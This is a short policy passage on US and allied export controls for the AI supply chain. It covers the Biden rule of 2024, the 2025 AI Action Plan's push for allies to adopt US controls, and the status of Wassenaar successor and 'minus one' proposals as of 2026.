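The Biden administration presented its September 2024 rule as a way to develop controls with like-minded countries. The Trump administration has also endorsed plurilateral controls, but has put more emphasis on getting allies to accept American rules. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* recommended expanding such controls across the AI supply chain without relying solely on multilateral treaty bodies. Wassenaar was presumably one of the bodies meant, although it is not based on a treaty.

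The plan urged allies to adopt US controls and not to replace the sales that American companies gave up. If allies did replace those sales, it recommended using the foreign direct product rule and tariffs to make them comply. The plan also mentioned developing new controls with allies, but it started from existing American ones. Wolf and Weinstein want members to identify the items together.

As of December 2026, no government appears to have established a successor to Wassenaar or a formal "minus one" body. The idea has advanced furthest in the EU, whose members made a second joint declaration in 2026. Under the MATCH Act, Washington would pursue an agreement limited to chipmaking tools.
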